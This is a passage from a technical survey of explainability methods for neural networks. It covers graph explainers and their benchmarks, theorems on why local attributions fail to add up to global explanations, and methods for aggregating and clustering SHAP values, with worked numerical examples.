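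SubgraphX searches connected subgraphs directly, removing nodes with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many sequences of removals and spends more time on the promising ones. It ranks the subgraphs by Shapley value. In the toy network, the score rises by 6 only when the nitrogen and both oxygens are present, so as separate players they get 2 each. If the nitrogen and one oxygen form a single player, that pair and the other oxygen get 3 each. The complete nitro group gets 6, but so does the nitro group together with the ring, so the Shapley value alone doesn't favor the smaller subgraph.

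GNN-LRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation to graphs. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method treats the network as a polynomial near the given input and scores walks instead of nodes or edges. A walk is a route information takes through the graph, with one step per layer, such as oxygen to nitrogen to carbon. Scoring walks separates influences that a score per atom would merge. But even a small molecule has many walks. If an atom can also pass information to itself, nitrobenzene has 85 in a two-layer network and 269 in a three-layer one.

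### Does the network use the planted pattern?

As with time series, researchers often build the correct explanation into the data. In the BA-Shapes dataset of Ying and colleagues, 80 "houses" of five nodes each are attached to a random graph of 300 nodes. The network has to classify each node as the top, middle or bottom of a house, or as outside all houses. The house counts as the correct explanation for its nodes. On four datasets of this kind, GNNExplainer was on average 17.1% more accurate than gradients and attention.

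Faber and colleagues (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, objected that a network may not use the planted pattern. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their reasons. If one class contains pattern A and the other contains pattern B, a network can predict the first class by default and detect only B. Pattern A would then be the wrong explanation, even though it defines the class. Part of a pattern may also be enough for the prediction. And if the pattern always surrounds the node being classified, an explanation method can find it by picking the node's nearest neighbours, without examining the network.

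Later results support the objection. Himmelhuber and colleagues gave a trained network only parts of a house and found that a triangle or a square was enough for it to classify the middle nodes correctly. *GraphFramEx* (2022) found that personalized PageRank, which ranks nodes by how easily a random walk from the target node reaches them, did best on synthetic benchmarks. PageRank ignores the trained network, so its success is as worrying as the resemblance between heatmaps and the output of an edge detector. Gradient methods did better on more complex graphs.

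The scoring can also make a method look better than it is. For the middle nodes of BA-Shapes, GNNExplainer had a 98% chance of ranking a random house edge above a random other edge. But almost all edges lie outside the house, so if even a few percent of them rank near the top, they can outnumber the house edges there. The area under the precision–recall curve, which accounts for this, was only 0.51. Ying and colleagues had also set the size of the explanation to the known size of the pattern, which a user wouldn't know in practice.

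*Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduces ShapeGGen, which generates synthetic graphs and is designed to avoid redundant patterns and trivial solutions. This makes planted patterns a fairer test of explanations, but researchers still need to check that the network being explained relies on those patterns.

### Removing the subgraph, or everything else

Fidelity tests do not need a planted answer. With p as the probability of the predicted class, G∖S as the graph without the explanation and G[S] as the explanation alone, *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) averages two differences over many graphs:

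$$\mathrm{Fid}^+ = p(G) - p(G\setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid}^- = p(G) - p(G[S])$$

A high Fid⁺ means that the subgraph is necessary for the prediction, and a low Fid⁻ means that it is sufficient. For the toy network's nitro group, Fid⁺ is about 0.9 and Fid⁻ is 0. A single nitrogen–oxygen bond has the same Fid⁺, because removing it also destroys the nitro group. But its Fid⁻ is also about 0.9, so the bond alone is an incomplete explanation.

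On BA-Shapes, Himmelhuber and colleagues found that keeping only GNNExplainer's subgraph changed the predicted class in 19% of cases, and keeping only PGExplainer's changed it in 18%. GNNExplainer's rate was 66% for the top nodes of the houses. *SliceGX* (2025) compared explainers on six datasets and reported SubgraphX scores for four. On all four, SubgraphX had a lower Fid⁻ than GNNExplainer and PGExplainer.

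As with images, the altered inputs may be unlike anything in the training data. For example, removing the oxygen atoms attached to a nitrogen may leave a molecule that cannot exist. *GInX-Eval* (2023) tested explanations without such unfamiliar graphs and found that some methods were no better than a random ranking of edges.

### Results on real molecules

Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk (2025), in *B-XAIC Dataset*, took 50,000 real molecules and set seven tasks with explicit rules, such as whether a molecule contains boron or more than four rings. They avoided experimental labels because a property such as mutagenicity may depend on more than the nitro group. To check whether the network used the intended atoms, they replaced those atoms with carbon. The F1 score fell from 99.8 to 0 for boron and from 99.3 to 8.6 for indole, a pair of fused rings. For a set of patterns that cause false alarms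 in drug screening, it fell only from 94.0 to 39.6, so the network may also rely on something else for that task.

The table shows their results for the most accurate type of network. "Present" is the chance that a method ranks a random atom or bond in the pattern above a random one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. "Absent" is the share of molecules without a relevant pattern in which, correctly, no atom or bond stood out.

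| Method | Atoms, present | Atoms, absent | Bonds, present | Bonds, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Gradient times input | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.85 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.67 | 0.68 | about 0.60 | 0.56 |
| PGExplainer | – | – | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| SubgraphX | 0.74 | 0.94 | – | – |

PGExplainer was the best at finding the relevant bonds, but it also highlighted bonds in 98% of the molecules where none were relevant. A chemist who sees a highlighted fragment therefore can't assume that the network found anything there. SubgraphX rarely made this mistake, though it was worse than the gradient methods at locating a pattern that was present. Both columns are needed, because a method that gave every atom the same score would get a perfect result for absent patterns.

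In *Measuring What Matters*, Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026) compared eight methods without assuming any correct explanation. They removed edges in the order each method ranked them and counted how often the prediction weakened faster than with a random order. For node classification, gradient times input scored 0.86 and GNNExplainer 0.54, where 0.5 is the level expected from chance. GNNExplainer came much closer when ranking node features, scoring 0.90 against 0.94 for gradient times input. It was slower, at 0.87 seconds per explanation compared with about 0.01, and repeated runs gave slightly different results. Ties count against a method, so the scores may be somewhat too low. The comparison contradicts the early view that gradients are unsuitable for graphs. It does not settle which method is best, because it left out PGExplainer, SubgraphX and GNN-LRP, which did not meet its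 requirements on tasks, outputs and software licences.

### Still one subgraph per prediction

Only PGExplainer's parameters are global, although Nerini and colleagues write that it produces "global explanations". One small network scores the edges of all graphs, so two nitro groups in similar surroundings will tend to get similar scores. But a user who explains 1,000 molecules receives 1,000 subgraphs and no statement of what they have in common. The shared network could in principle encode what they have in common, but it is itself a neural network that somebody would have to explain.

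Ying and colleagues tried to summarise a whole class by choosing a typical node, aligning other nodes' explanations with its explanation, and taking the median of the aligned edges as a prototype. The alignment is hard because a graph has no fixed positions and nodes in the same class have different surroundings. Finding the largest subgraph that several explanations share is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves it efficiently in all cases. They demonstrated the procedure on ten explanations at a time and called for more research. Other methods combine local subgraphs into logical formulas, as GLGExplainer does with PGExplainer's output in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025). Still others generate a new graph that the network assigns to a class with high confidence, as in *GNNInterpreter* (2022).

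## Why do local explanations not add up to a global one?

One local explanation was enough to explain the investor's whole linear model. For a deep network, a few thousand heatmaps, word scores or subgraphs could together form a global explanation if each one covered a known group of inputs and all of them used the same terms, but usually neither condition holds.

### A slope without a region

A network made of linear layers and ReLUs is piecewise linear. For a given input, each ReLU is either on or off, and as long as none switches, the network computes f(x) = w·x + b with fixed w and b. All inputs with the same on/off pattern form a region with flat sides, and a different w and b apply outside it.

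A ReLU network computes a linear function w·x + b in each region of its input space, and the gradient at x is the w of the region that contains x. This gives the network's exact slope inside that region but doesn't determine its slope elsewhere. For example, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, with slope −1 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Averaging the gradients over inputs spread evenly around 0 gives 0, the slope of a constant function. Averaging their absolute values gives 1, which would also fit f(x) = x. But the slopes together with their regions, plus the output at one point, determine the whole function.

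*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region R around the input, paired with a simple function g that should match the model inside R. Few methods supply both parts. Anchors returns a rule, such as "income above 50,000 dollars and age above 30", that defines a region where the prediction mostly stays the same. Gradients and LIME only imply a small neighbourhood of unstated size. For SHAP, both the region and the simple function are unclear.

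How much g explains depends on the size of R. If R contains only the input itself, g can be perfectly accurate but adds nothing to the prediction. A g that covers every input is a replacement for the whole model. Between these extremes, the share of inputs that a region covers shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose the features are independent and uniformly distributed, and a box covers half the range of each. With 10 features, the box contains about one input in 1,000, so covering all inputs takes at least 1,000 such boxes. With 20 features it takes at least a million, and with 100 features at least 10³⁰.

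Small regions also make explanations hard to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an auditor who receives predictions and explanations for a random sample of inputs, but cannot look inside the model. The error of one explanation is the share of inputs in its region where g and the model disagree:

$$L(x) = \Pr\big[g(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R\big]$$

The auditor wants to know how many explanations have an error above some threshold, such as 10%. The average error would not reveal this, because it is 5% both when every explanation is wrong for 5% of its region and when one explanation in ten is wrong for half of its region and the rest have no error. To estimate one explanation's error, the auditor needs other sampled inputs from its region. If each region contains one input in a million, a sample of 100,000 will usually contain no second input from a given region. Bhattacharjee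 and von Luxburg prove that the required sample grows as the regions shrink, and conclude that such audits are practically impossible for high-dimensional data unless the auditor gets more access to the model.

*XAudit* (2022) reports more encouraging results on a related task, using explanations to audit the model itself. The auditor still needs many queries in the worst case, but every type of explanation considerably reduced the average number in the experiments.

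*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) considers how much one explanation can reveal if its region is unknown. The paper starts with all the functions that the model could be, given its prediction at x, and keeps only those that would also produce the same explanation at x. It calls the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the starting set, as measured by how well the functions in each set can fit random labels.

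A gradient is not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, because a function with the right output and slope at x can do almost anything elsewhere. SHAP values are likewise not informative if the model could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if we assume small slopes and curvature, and SHAP values do if we assume shallow trees. Guaranteeing that an explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of x also makes it informative, since the guarantee specifies where the explanation applies. Günther and colleagues analyse tabular data and leave the consequences for image classifiers to future work.

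Methods that satisfy completeness (scores add up to the change in output from the baseline) take more than one region into account, but this makes their scores harder to assign to any one region. For 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the complete attribution against baseline 0 is 1, although the slope there is 0. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a general proof by Srinivas and Fleuret that a complete attribution for a piecewise linear model cannot depend only on the weights that apply at the input. The score of 1 therefore mixes the flat region around x = 2 with the sloped region between it and the baseline, without describing either separately.

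### What lines up across inputs

Combining explanations also requires each entry to have the same meaning every time. In a table it does, because the third column contains income for every applicant. The channels of a time series work in the same way. For neural networks that predict failures in mobile phone networks, *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) adds up each channel's scores over the T time steps and averages the totals over N predictions:

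$$\psi_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varphi_{n,c,t}$$

When a user sums a channel's scores over time, the total doesn't show when the channel mattered, whether the user chooses signed or absolute scores. For example, if a channel scores 0.4 at one time step and −0.4 at the next, its signed total is 0 and its absolute total is 0.8.

Images, text and graphs have no such shared coordinates. The average heatmap over a thousand elephant photographs would mostly show where elephants tend to appear in the frame. The problem is worse for molecules because their atoms are numbered arbitrarily. Renumbering the atoms would change the average without changing any molecule or prediction.

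Somebody has to decide which parts of different inputs correspond before pooling their scores, for instance by naming the segments of every image. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) points out that the widely used Segment Anything Model outlines objects without labelling them, so segmentation alone doesn't link a segment in one photograph to a segment in another.

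Architecture-specific methods also produce different kinds of output, so their explanations can't all be averaged together. Grad-CAM gives a coarse grid (such as 7 × 7), relevance propagation gives a signed score for each input part, contextual decomposition gives a score for a phrase, and GNNExplainer gives a set of edges.

Even when every method scores the same table columns, the scales can differ. *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) averages the attributions of a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest and a neural network. To make them comparable, it first rescales the network's attribution vector to length 1. This turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8). The signs and ranking stay the same, but the scores no longer show how much each feature changed the output.

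Different architectures may nevertheless rely on similar content. Kadir, Addluri and Sonntag (2023) ran a small study, *Harmonizing Feature Attributions Across Deep Learning Architectures*, in which they used one network's heatmaps to select the important parts of photographs and showed only those parts to other networks. With heatmaps from a vision transformer, the accuracy of two convolutional networks fell only from 75.9% to 71.9% and from 77.3% to 73.1%. When they made the transformer's heatmaps with Grad-CAM instead, accuracy fell to 44.2% and 43.5%. The choice of heatmap method made a much larger difference than the choice of network. The result shows that the selected parts are enough for both kinds of network to recognise the object, but not that both use them in the same way.

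### Rare behaviour and lost interactions

Tables avoid the problem of missing coordinates, but a collection of explanations can only include behaviour that occurs in the sample. Suppose that a model relies on a shortcut in 0.1% of cases. The probability that 1,000 random inputs include none of these cases is

$$(1-0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If a model uses a shortcut on 0.1% of inputs, a random sample needs 2,995 inputs for a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Averaging the explanations can still hide the shortcut. If its feature has a score of 10 on those inputs and 0 on the rest, its mean score is 0.01. A feature with a score of 0.05 on every input would rank above it, although the shortcut alone may decide the cases where it occurs.

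Averages can also lose the logic of a model when the sample contains every possible input. Consider two features that are each either −1 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and two models:

$$f(x) = x_1x_2, \qquad g(x) = \frac{x_1+x_2}{2}$$

In the product f, the expected output is 0 when only x₁ is known, since x₂ is as likely to be −1 as 1. The first feature SHAP adds therefore contributes nothing, and the second contributes the whole product. Averaging over both orders gives each feature x₁x₂/2. In g, each feature contributes half its own value in either order.

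| x₁ | x₂ | Product f | SHAP values for f | Sum g | SHAP values for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | 0.5, −0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 | 0 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

In both models, each feature has a mean SHAP value of 0 and a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5, so the usual bar chart of feature importance would be identical. But raising x₁ from −1 to 1 always raises g by 1, while it raises f by 2 if x₂ is 1 and lowers f by 2 if x₂ is −1.

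For any number n of such features, the product and the average both give each feature a mean absolute SHAP value of 1/n.

In this example the averaging causes most of the loss, because three of the four rows have different SHAP values for f and g. A plot of x₁'s SHAP value against x₁ would show the difference. For g, each value of x₁ has a single SHAP value, but for f, each has both 0.5 and −0.5, which suggests that another feature is involved. But someone who saw only the explanation of the input (1, 1) could not distinguish the models, because their outputs and SHAP values agree there.

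### A feature can matter and still score zero

The bar chart for f and g at least shows that both features matter. Researchers often rely on mean absolute SHAP values to show which features matter and deserve attention. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, list ten recent scientific papers that do so, including one on wastewater treatment that picked the top 4 of 32 features for closer study. They then show that a feature can have a SHAP value of exactly 0 on all the data even though the model's output on that data depends on the feature.

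Their main example is a function on a ring-shaped set of data, but four points are enough to produce the effect. Let the data be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), all equally likely, and let the model be

$$f(x) = x_1\,(1-4x_2^2)$$

At all four points, the output is simply x₁. Because SHAP usually treats missing features as independent, it also runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data, such as (1, 1), where the output is −3. For the input (1, 0), the contribution of x₁ depends on the order:

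- If x₁ comes first, x₂ is still unknown. It is 0 half the time and ±1 the other half, so the expected output is ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1. The average output over the data is 0, so x₁ contributes −1.
- If x₁ comes second, x₂ = 0 is already known and the expected output is 0. Setting x₁ to 1 raises the output to 1, so x₁ contributes 1.

The average is 0. The SHAP values have to sum to the output of 1, so x₂ gets all of it, even though its value is 0. At (−1, 0), x₂ gets −1, and at the other two points both features get 0. The mean absolute SHAP value is therefore 0 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂, although x₁ alone determines the output on the data.

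To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the table separately before computing the SHAP values. Shuffling breaks the links between columns, so combinations such as (1, 1) now appear among the inputs. In the example, x₁ gets a SHAP value of −2 at (1, 1), and its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is 0 on all such combinations exactly when the model ignores the feature on all of them.

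A second theorem covers values that are small but not 0. It assumes that the output lies between 0 and 1. If there are d features and one of them has a mean absolute SHAP value of at most ε on the shuffled data, then some function g that does not use this feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big] < d^2\varepsilon$$

The expectation is over the shuffled data. A similar guarantee holds for Kernel SHAP, with an extra term for sampling error, even if it approximates the true Shapley values badly.

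The bound is loose, though. A function that always returns 0.5 already has a mean squared error of at most 0.25. With 10 features, the bound improves on this only if ε is below 0.0025, and with 100 features only if it is below 0.000025. A high score on shuffled data also doesn't prove that a feature matters in practice. In the example, x₂ still scores 0.5 after shuffling because it affects the output on combinations that never occur in the real data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found their own examples by solving an optimisation problem, so it is still unclear how often ordinary training produces such models.

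### Guessing how the output would change

People also use attributions to answer what-if questions, such as whether a higher income would help a loan applicant or whether a watermark affects a diagnosis. Bilodeau and colleagues show that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be useless for such questions. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of one function per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

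The problem arises even with a single feature. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. Completeness requires the attribution to equal f(2) − f(0). Three functions can all be 0 at both points while one is rising at 2, another is falling, and the third is flat. All three get an attribution of 0, so the attribution doesn't determine whether a higher input would raise the output. Changing a function's value at the baseline can also give it any other attribution without affecting its behaviour near 2. Linearity extends the argument to many features.

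For the general result, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the input, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the user's guaranteed rate of correct answers for one kind, and sensitivity is the rate for the other. They prove that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and always giving the same answer scores 1 on one and 0 on the other. The attribution therefore cannot guarantee better results than guessing.

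The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the input, with some baseline values outside the range in question. It also assumes that the possible models include functions that combine the behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and for them attributions do answer the question. The plain gradient also works if the change is small enough, since it doesn't depend on a distant baseline.

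Because trained networks may not be worst cases, Bilodeau and colleagues also consider a very simple family of functions, axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. At x = 1 and for certain baselines, a complete and linear attribution has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of these functions.

They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every comparison. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, all the methods performed close to chance, but each feature was a single pixel, so the result may not hold for larger patches.

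Running the model repeatedly does work, but the number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose the output never changes faster than the input, and a user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. According to their formula, five random trials have about a 92% chance of detecting such an effect. For ten features that can all change together, it takes roughly 20,000 trials.

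However, the theorem is about a single attribution, and a large collection can contain more information. With one feature and a fixed baseline of 0, complete attributions at every x would give f(x) − f(0) for every x, which is the entire function up to a constant. But the model's outputs on all these inputs would already provide the same information.

### Where the global question is easier

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove that for one exact type of explanation, a neural network's individual predictions are harder to explain than the whole network, contrary to what most people would expect. They assume that every feature and the output are either 0 or 1, though many of their results carry over to numerical features.

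A set of features is sufficient for an input if fixing those features at their values in that input guarantees the same prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every input. A set is contrastive for an input if changing only features in that set can flip the prediction.

The contrastive sets of individual inputs, which show what could have changed each prediction, determine which sets of features are globally sufficient. A globally sufficient set must share at least one feature with every contrastive set of every input. Otherwise, a prediction could change even with the whole sufficient set held fixed. Bassan and colleagues give the example of the contrastive sets {1, 2}, {2, 3, 4} and {4, 5, 6}. No single feature appears in all three, but {2, 4} shares a feature with each, so the smallest sufficient set has two features.

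The example illustrates the principle, but its list could not be complete for a real model. Both {2, 4} and {2, 5} would work, whereas Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one minimal globally sufficient set. The set is unique because a complete list always includes single features. If changing features 1 and 2 together flips a prediction, then changing them one after the other flips it at one of the two steps, so one of them can flip a prediction alone. The minimal globally sufficient set consists of exactly those features that can flip a prediction alone for at least one input.

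In a majority vote among five people, a global explanation must include all five votes, because each can be the deciding one. But if all five people vote yes, any three of those votes guarantee the result, so this unanimous vote has ten minimal local explanations. With 21 voters, a unanimous vote has 352,716.

This difference affects how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set:

| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
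|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |

A problem that can be solved in polynomial time has an efficient algorithm. NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no known efficient algorithm, and researchers believe Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still. In a neural network, even checking whether a given set is sufficient is coNP-complete. The global problem needs only one such check per feature, while the local problem may require searching through exponentially many sets and checking each one.

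For linear classifiers the order is reversed. The weights show exactly how much each feature contributes to one prediction, so it is easy to pick the features that settle it. It is harder to tell whether a feature with a small weight ever matters, because such a feature matters only when the other features add up to almost exactly the decision threshold. Finding such a combination resembles subset-sum, the hard problem of deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to a given total.

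So global explanations are not always harder than local ones, contrary to the usual intuition. But the result doesn't make neural networks easy to understand as a whole. The global question is easier partly because its answer only lists the features that the model ever uses, without explaining how it uses them. Such a list can still be valuable. If a loan model's list does not include the applicant's sex, then changing that entry alone can never change a decision.

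For images, a list of features sufficient to determine the network's decision on every possible input would probably be almost useless. Nearly every pixel can change the network's decision on some borderline image, so for images of 224 × 224 pixels the list would contain close to all 50,176 of them. Only a small fraction of those pixels may matter in a given photograph, and the list does not show which ones.

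According to the theorems, local explanations do add up if they cover every possible input, because merging one minimal sufficient set for each input gives exactly the global set. But 30 binary features already allow more than a billion inputs, and a random sample could miss a feature that rarely matters. The results differ for other types of explanation. In a neural network, checking whether a feature is necessary is easier for one input than for all inputs, while counting how often a fixed set of features preserves the prediction is equally hard in both cases.

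### Correlated features and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint from May 2026, argues more broadly that when features are correlated, no ranking can be all three of faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts all features in order, not that the scores add up to the output. The core argument is that if two columns contain almost the same information, training can produce one model that relies more on the first column and an equally good one that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking has to swap the order of the two columns between these models, so it cannot be stable.

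The researchers give the example of a credit model that uses income and the debt-to-income ratio. Over 20 training runs, each feature can rank as the more important one about half the time. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting features as tied when their averages are too close to rank.

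The core argument seems sound wherever such pairs of models exist, but it concerns the training process, so a bank that uses one fixed model can still have a faithful ranking for that model. The other claims are recent and need independent checks. Caraker and colleagues used Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but several of their quantitative results depend on assumptions about training that Lean cannot test against real models. The preprint also misdescribes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both.

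### What the theorems leave open

The strictest limits come from missing information. Nobody can tell the product from the sum using two identical bar charts, however much computing power they have. Similarly, nobody can infer from a SHAP value how the output responds to a change without knowing more about the model. But these limits do not apply to someone who keeps the individual explanations, runs the model again or examines its weights.

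A complete collection of local explanations for a ReLU network is possible in principle, because the network has a finite number of regions. A list of their boundaries, slopes and constants would describe the network's output on every input. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, making the list too long for anyone to read. The list would also describe only what the network computes, not how its layers compute it.

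Much less is known about the networks that people train in practice. They may use far fewer patterns than the worst cases in the theorems, so a modest number of explanations could cover most of their behaviour. Günther and colleagues doubt this, and conjecture that a model with useful local explanations for all inputs must already be simple. They have proved versions of this conjecture for particular explanation methods and classes of functions, but the general one remains open.

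## What do averages, clusters and selected examples reveal?

Ten thousand explanations are too many to read one by one, so researchers average them, sort them into clusters or pick a few to read. These methods are easiest to apply to tabular data, because a column has the same meaning in every row.

### Importance without direction

The usual summary of the SHAP values for a table is the mean of their absolute values. With φᵢⱼ as the score of feature j in row i, and m rows, the importance of feature j is

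$$I_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|\varphi_{ij}|$$

This score can be the same for a product and a sum, and it can be 0 for a feature the model depends on. It also doesn't show whether a higher feature value raises or lowers the output.

Suppose a model predicts electricity demand as 3x₁² + x₂, where x₁ is −1 on cold days, 0 on mild days and 1 on hot days, and x₂ is 1 on weekdays and −1 at weekends. The data contain every combination equally often. The SHAP value of temperature is 1 on cold and hot days and −2 on mild days, so its importance, the mean absolute SHAP value, is (1 + 2 + 1)/3 ≈ 1.33. The importance of the day of the week is 1. Temperature ranks first, but the average doesn't show that predicted demand is higher on cold and hot days than on mild ones.

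In *ϕ-Table*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) propose supplementing the SHAP importance ranking with a linear regression of the model's output on the top-ranked features. They report each feature's slope with a confidence interval, the share of the variation in the model's output that the regression reproduces (its fidelity), and how much the slopes change with a different random sample of rows.

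In the electricity example, the slope for temperature is 0 and the fidelity is one third, which indicates that straight lines miss most of what the model does. The extra columns would also tell the product from the sum, because the regression reproduces the sum perfectly but captures none of the product.

Kim and colleagues tried the table on random forests trained on seven public datasets. Three of them show how the added figures can diverge:

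| Dataset | Top features without a clear direction | Fidelity | Average change in slopes after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plant output | 0% | 0.98 | 1% |
| Bike rentals | 36% | 0.40 | 13% |
| California house prices | 12% | 0.80 | 65% |

The house-price model has fairly high fidelity but very unstable slopes, which can happen when two columns are nearly identical. For example, if the output is x₁ + x₂ and x₁ almost equals x₂, slopes of 1 and 1 predict about as well as slopes of 2 and 0.

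The table still summarizes each feature with a straight line, so the U-shaped effect of temperature would appear only as the lack of a direction. The confidence intervals also don't account for the possibility that SHAP would have selected different features from another sample.

### Splitting the rows into groups

Users interested in a particular group of rows can average the explanations for that group alone. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (Cavus, Stańdo and Biecek, 2023) does this with models that predict the chance of a shot becoming a goal. It aggregates SHAP values over the shots of one team or player, because a coach learns little from one shot or from all shots in a league.

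Signed averages have an advantage here because they preserve completeness, which averages of absolute values may not. Suppose a player's shots have an average predicted chance of scoring of 0.15, compared with 0.10 for all shots. The player's average SHAP values must then add up to the difference of 0.05, perhaps with 0.04 from distance, 0.02 from angle and −0.01 from everything else.

But a user can overlook a group that matters. Global Attribution Mapping (GAM), which Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, finds groups by clustering the attributions:

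1. Drop the signs and rescale each attribution so that its scores add up to 1.
2. Measure how differently each pair of attributions ranks the features.
3. Choose K attributions as centres, assign every other attribution to the nearest centre, and adjust the centres until they stop changing.

Ibrahim and colleagues use two distances to compare attributions. One of them adds up wᵢwⱼ for every pair of features that the two attributions rank in opposite orders. Here wᵢ is the product of feature i's two scores, so disagreement about important features counts more. The distance between (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) is 0.18 × 0.18 ≈ 0.032. If the last two features swap places instead, the distance is only 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009.

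GAM returns K actual attributions, each with the number of rows it represents. In one test, feature A determined the class in half of the rows and feature B in the other half. GAM returned one attribution with 93% of the importance on A, representing 953 rows, and another with 95% on B, representing 1,047 rows. A single average would have given each feature about half of the importance. When A mattered in 75% of the rows, GAM put 72% of them in A's group.

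The groups were less distinct for a network that classifies mushrooms as poisonous or edible. Spore colour was the most important feature for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest, but the three groups shared an average of eight of their top ten features. The ranking also varied slightly with the baseline. Because GAM drops the signs of the attributions, it would put every row of both the product and the sum into one cluster, with half the importance on each feature.

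Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that SHAP values are a poor starting point for finding groups. They use a model that switches between two formulas:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0\\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0\end{cases}$$

Suppose that features vary independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. For an input with x₁ = x₂ = 0.2, x₃ = x₄ = 0.8 and x₆ = −0.5, the output is 0.4 and does not depend on x₃ or x₄. But SHAP gives x₃ and x₄ 0.20 each, and x₁ and x₂ only 0.15 each. When SHAP adds x₃ before x₆, the other formula might still apply, so SHAP credits x₃ for its effect in that formula.

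Their own method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse the prediction for each row becomes when a model has to do without one feature. It clusters the rows by these losses and averages the losses within each cluster. A new input then receives the averages of its nearest cluster. Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three artificial models in which they knew the relevant features for every row. The table gives the percentage of these features that each method ranked at the top:

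| Method | Two linear formulas | Two nonlinear formulas | Several formulas with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| One global ranking | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO with the true groups | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The last row suggests that most of R-LOCO's errors come from the clustering. Amoukou and Brunel describe a case in which this clustering must fail. If the output is x₂ when x₁ is positive and −x₂ when x₁ is negative, leaving out either feature produces the same squared error for both signs of x₁, so the two groups look identical. Including the signed errors in the clustering separates them.

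They then tested R-LOCO on two real tabular datasets by replacing the top-ranked features with zeros and measuring how much the predictions worsened. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the house-price data, it did best for the first three features, and another regional method did slightly better after that. This test somewhat favours R-LOCO because R-LOCO also defines importance as a loss of predictive accuracy. R-LOCO can also miss features that a model uses. If two columns contain the same information, leaving out either one doesn't worsen the predictions, so both score 0.

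On the diabetes data, clustering the SHAP values and averaging them within each cluster did not improve on ordinary SHAP. So splitting the rows into clusters helps only if the scores differ between the groups that matter.

### Choosing explanations to read

Another option is to show a user a few complete explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues introduced a way of choosing them together with LIME, called submodular pick or SP-LIME. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, set out its two formulas. With Wᵢⱼ as the score of feature j in explanation i, a feature's importance is

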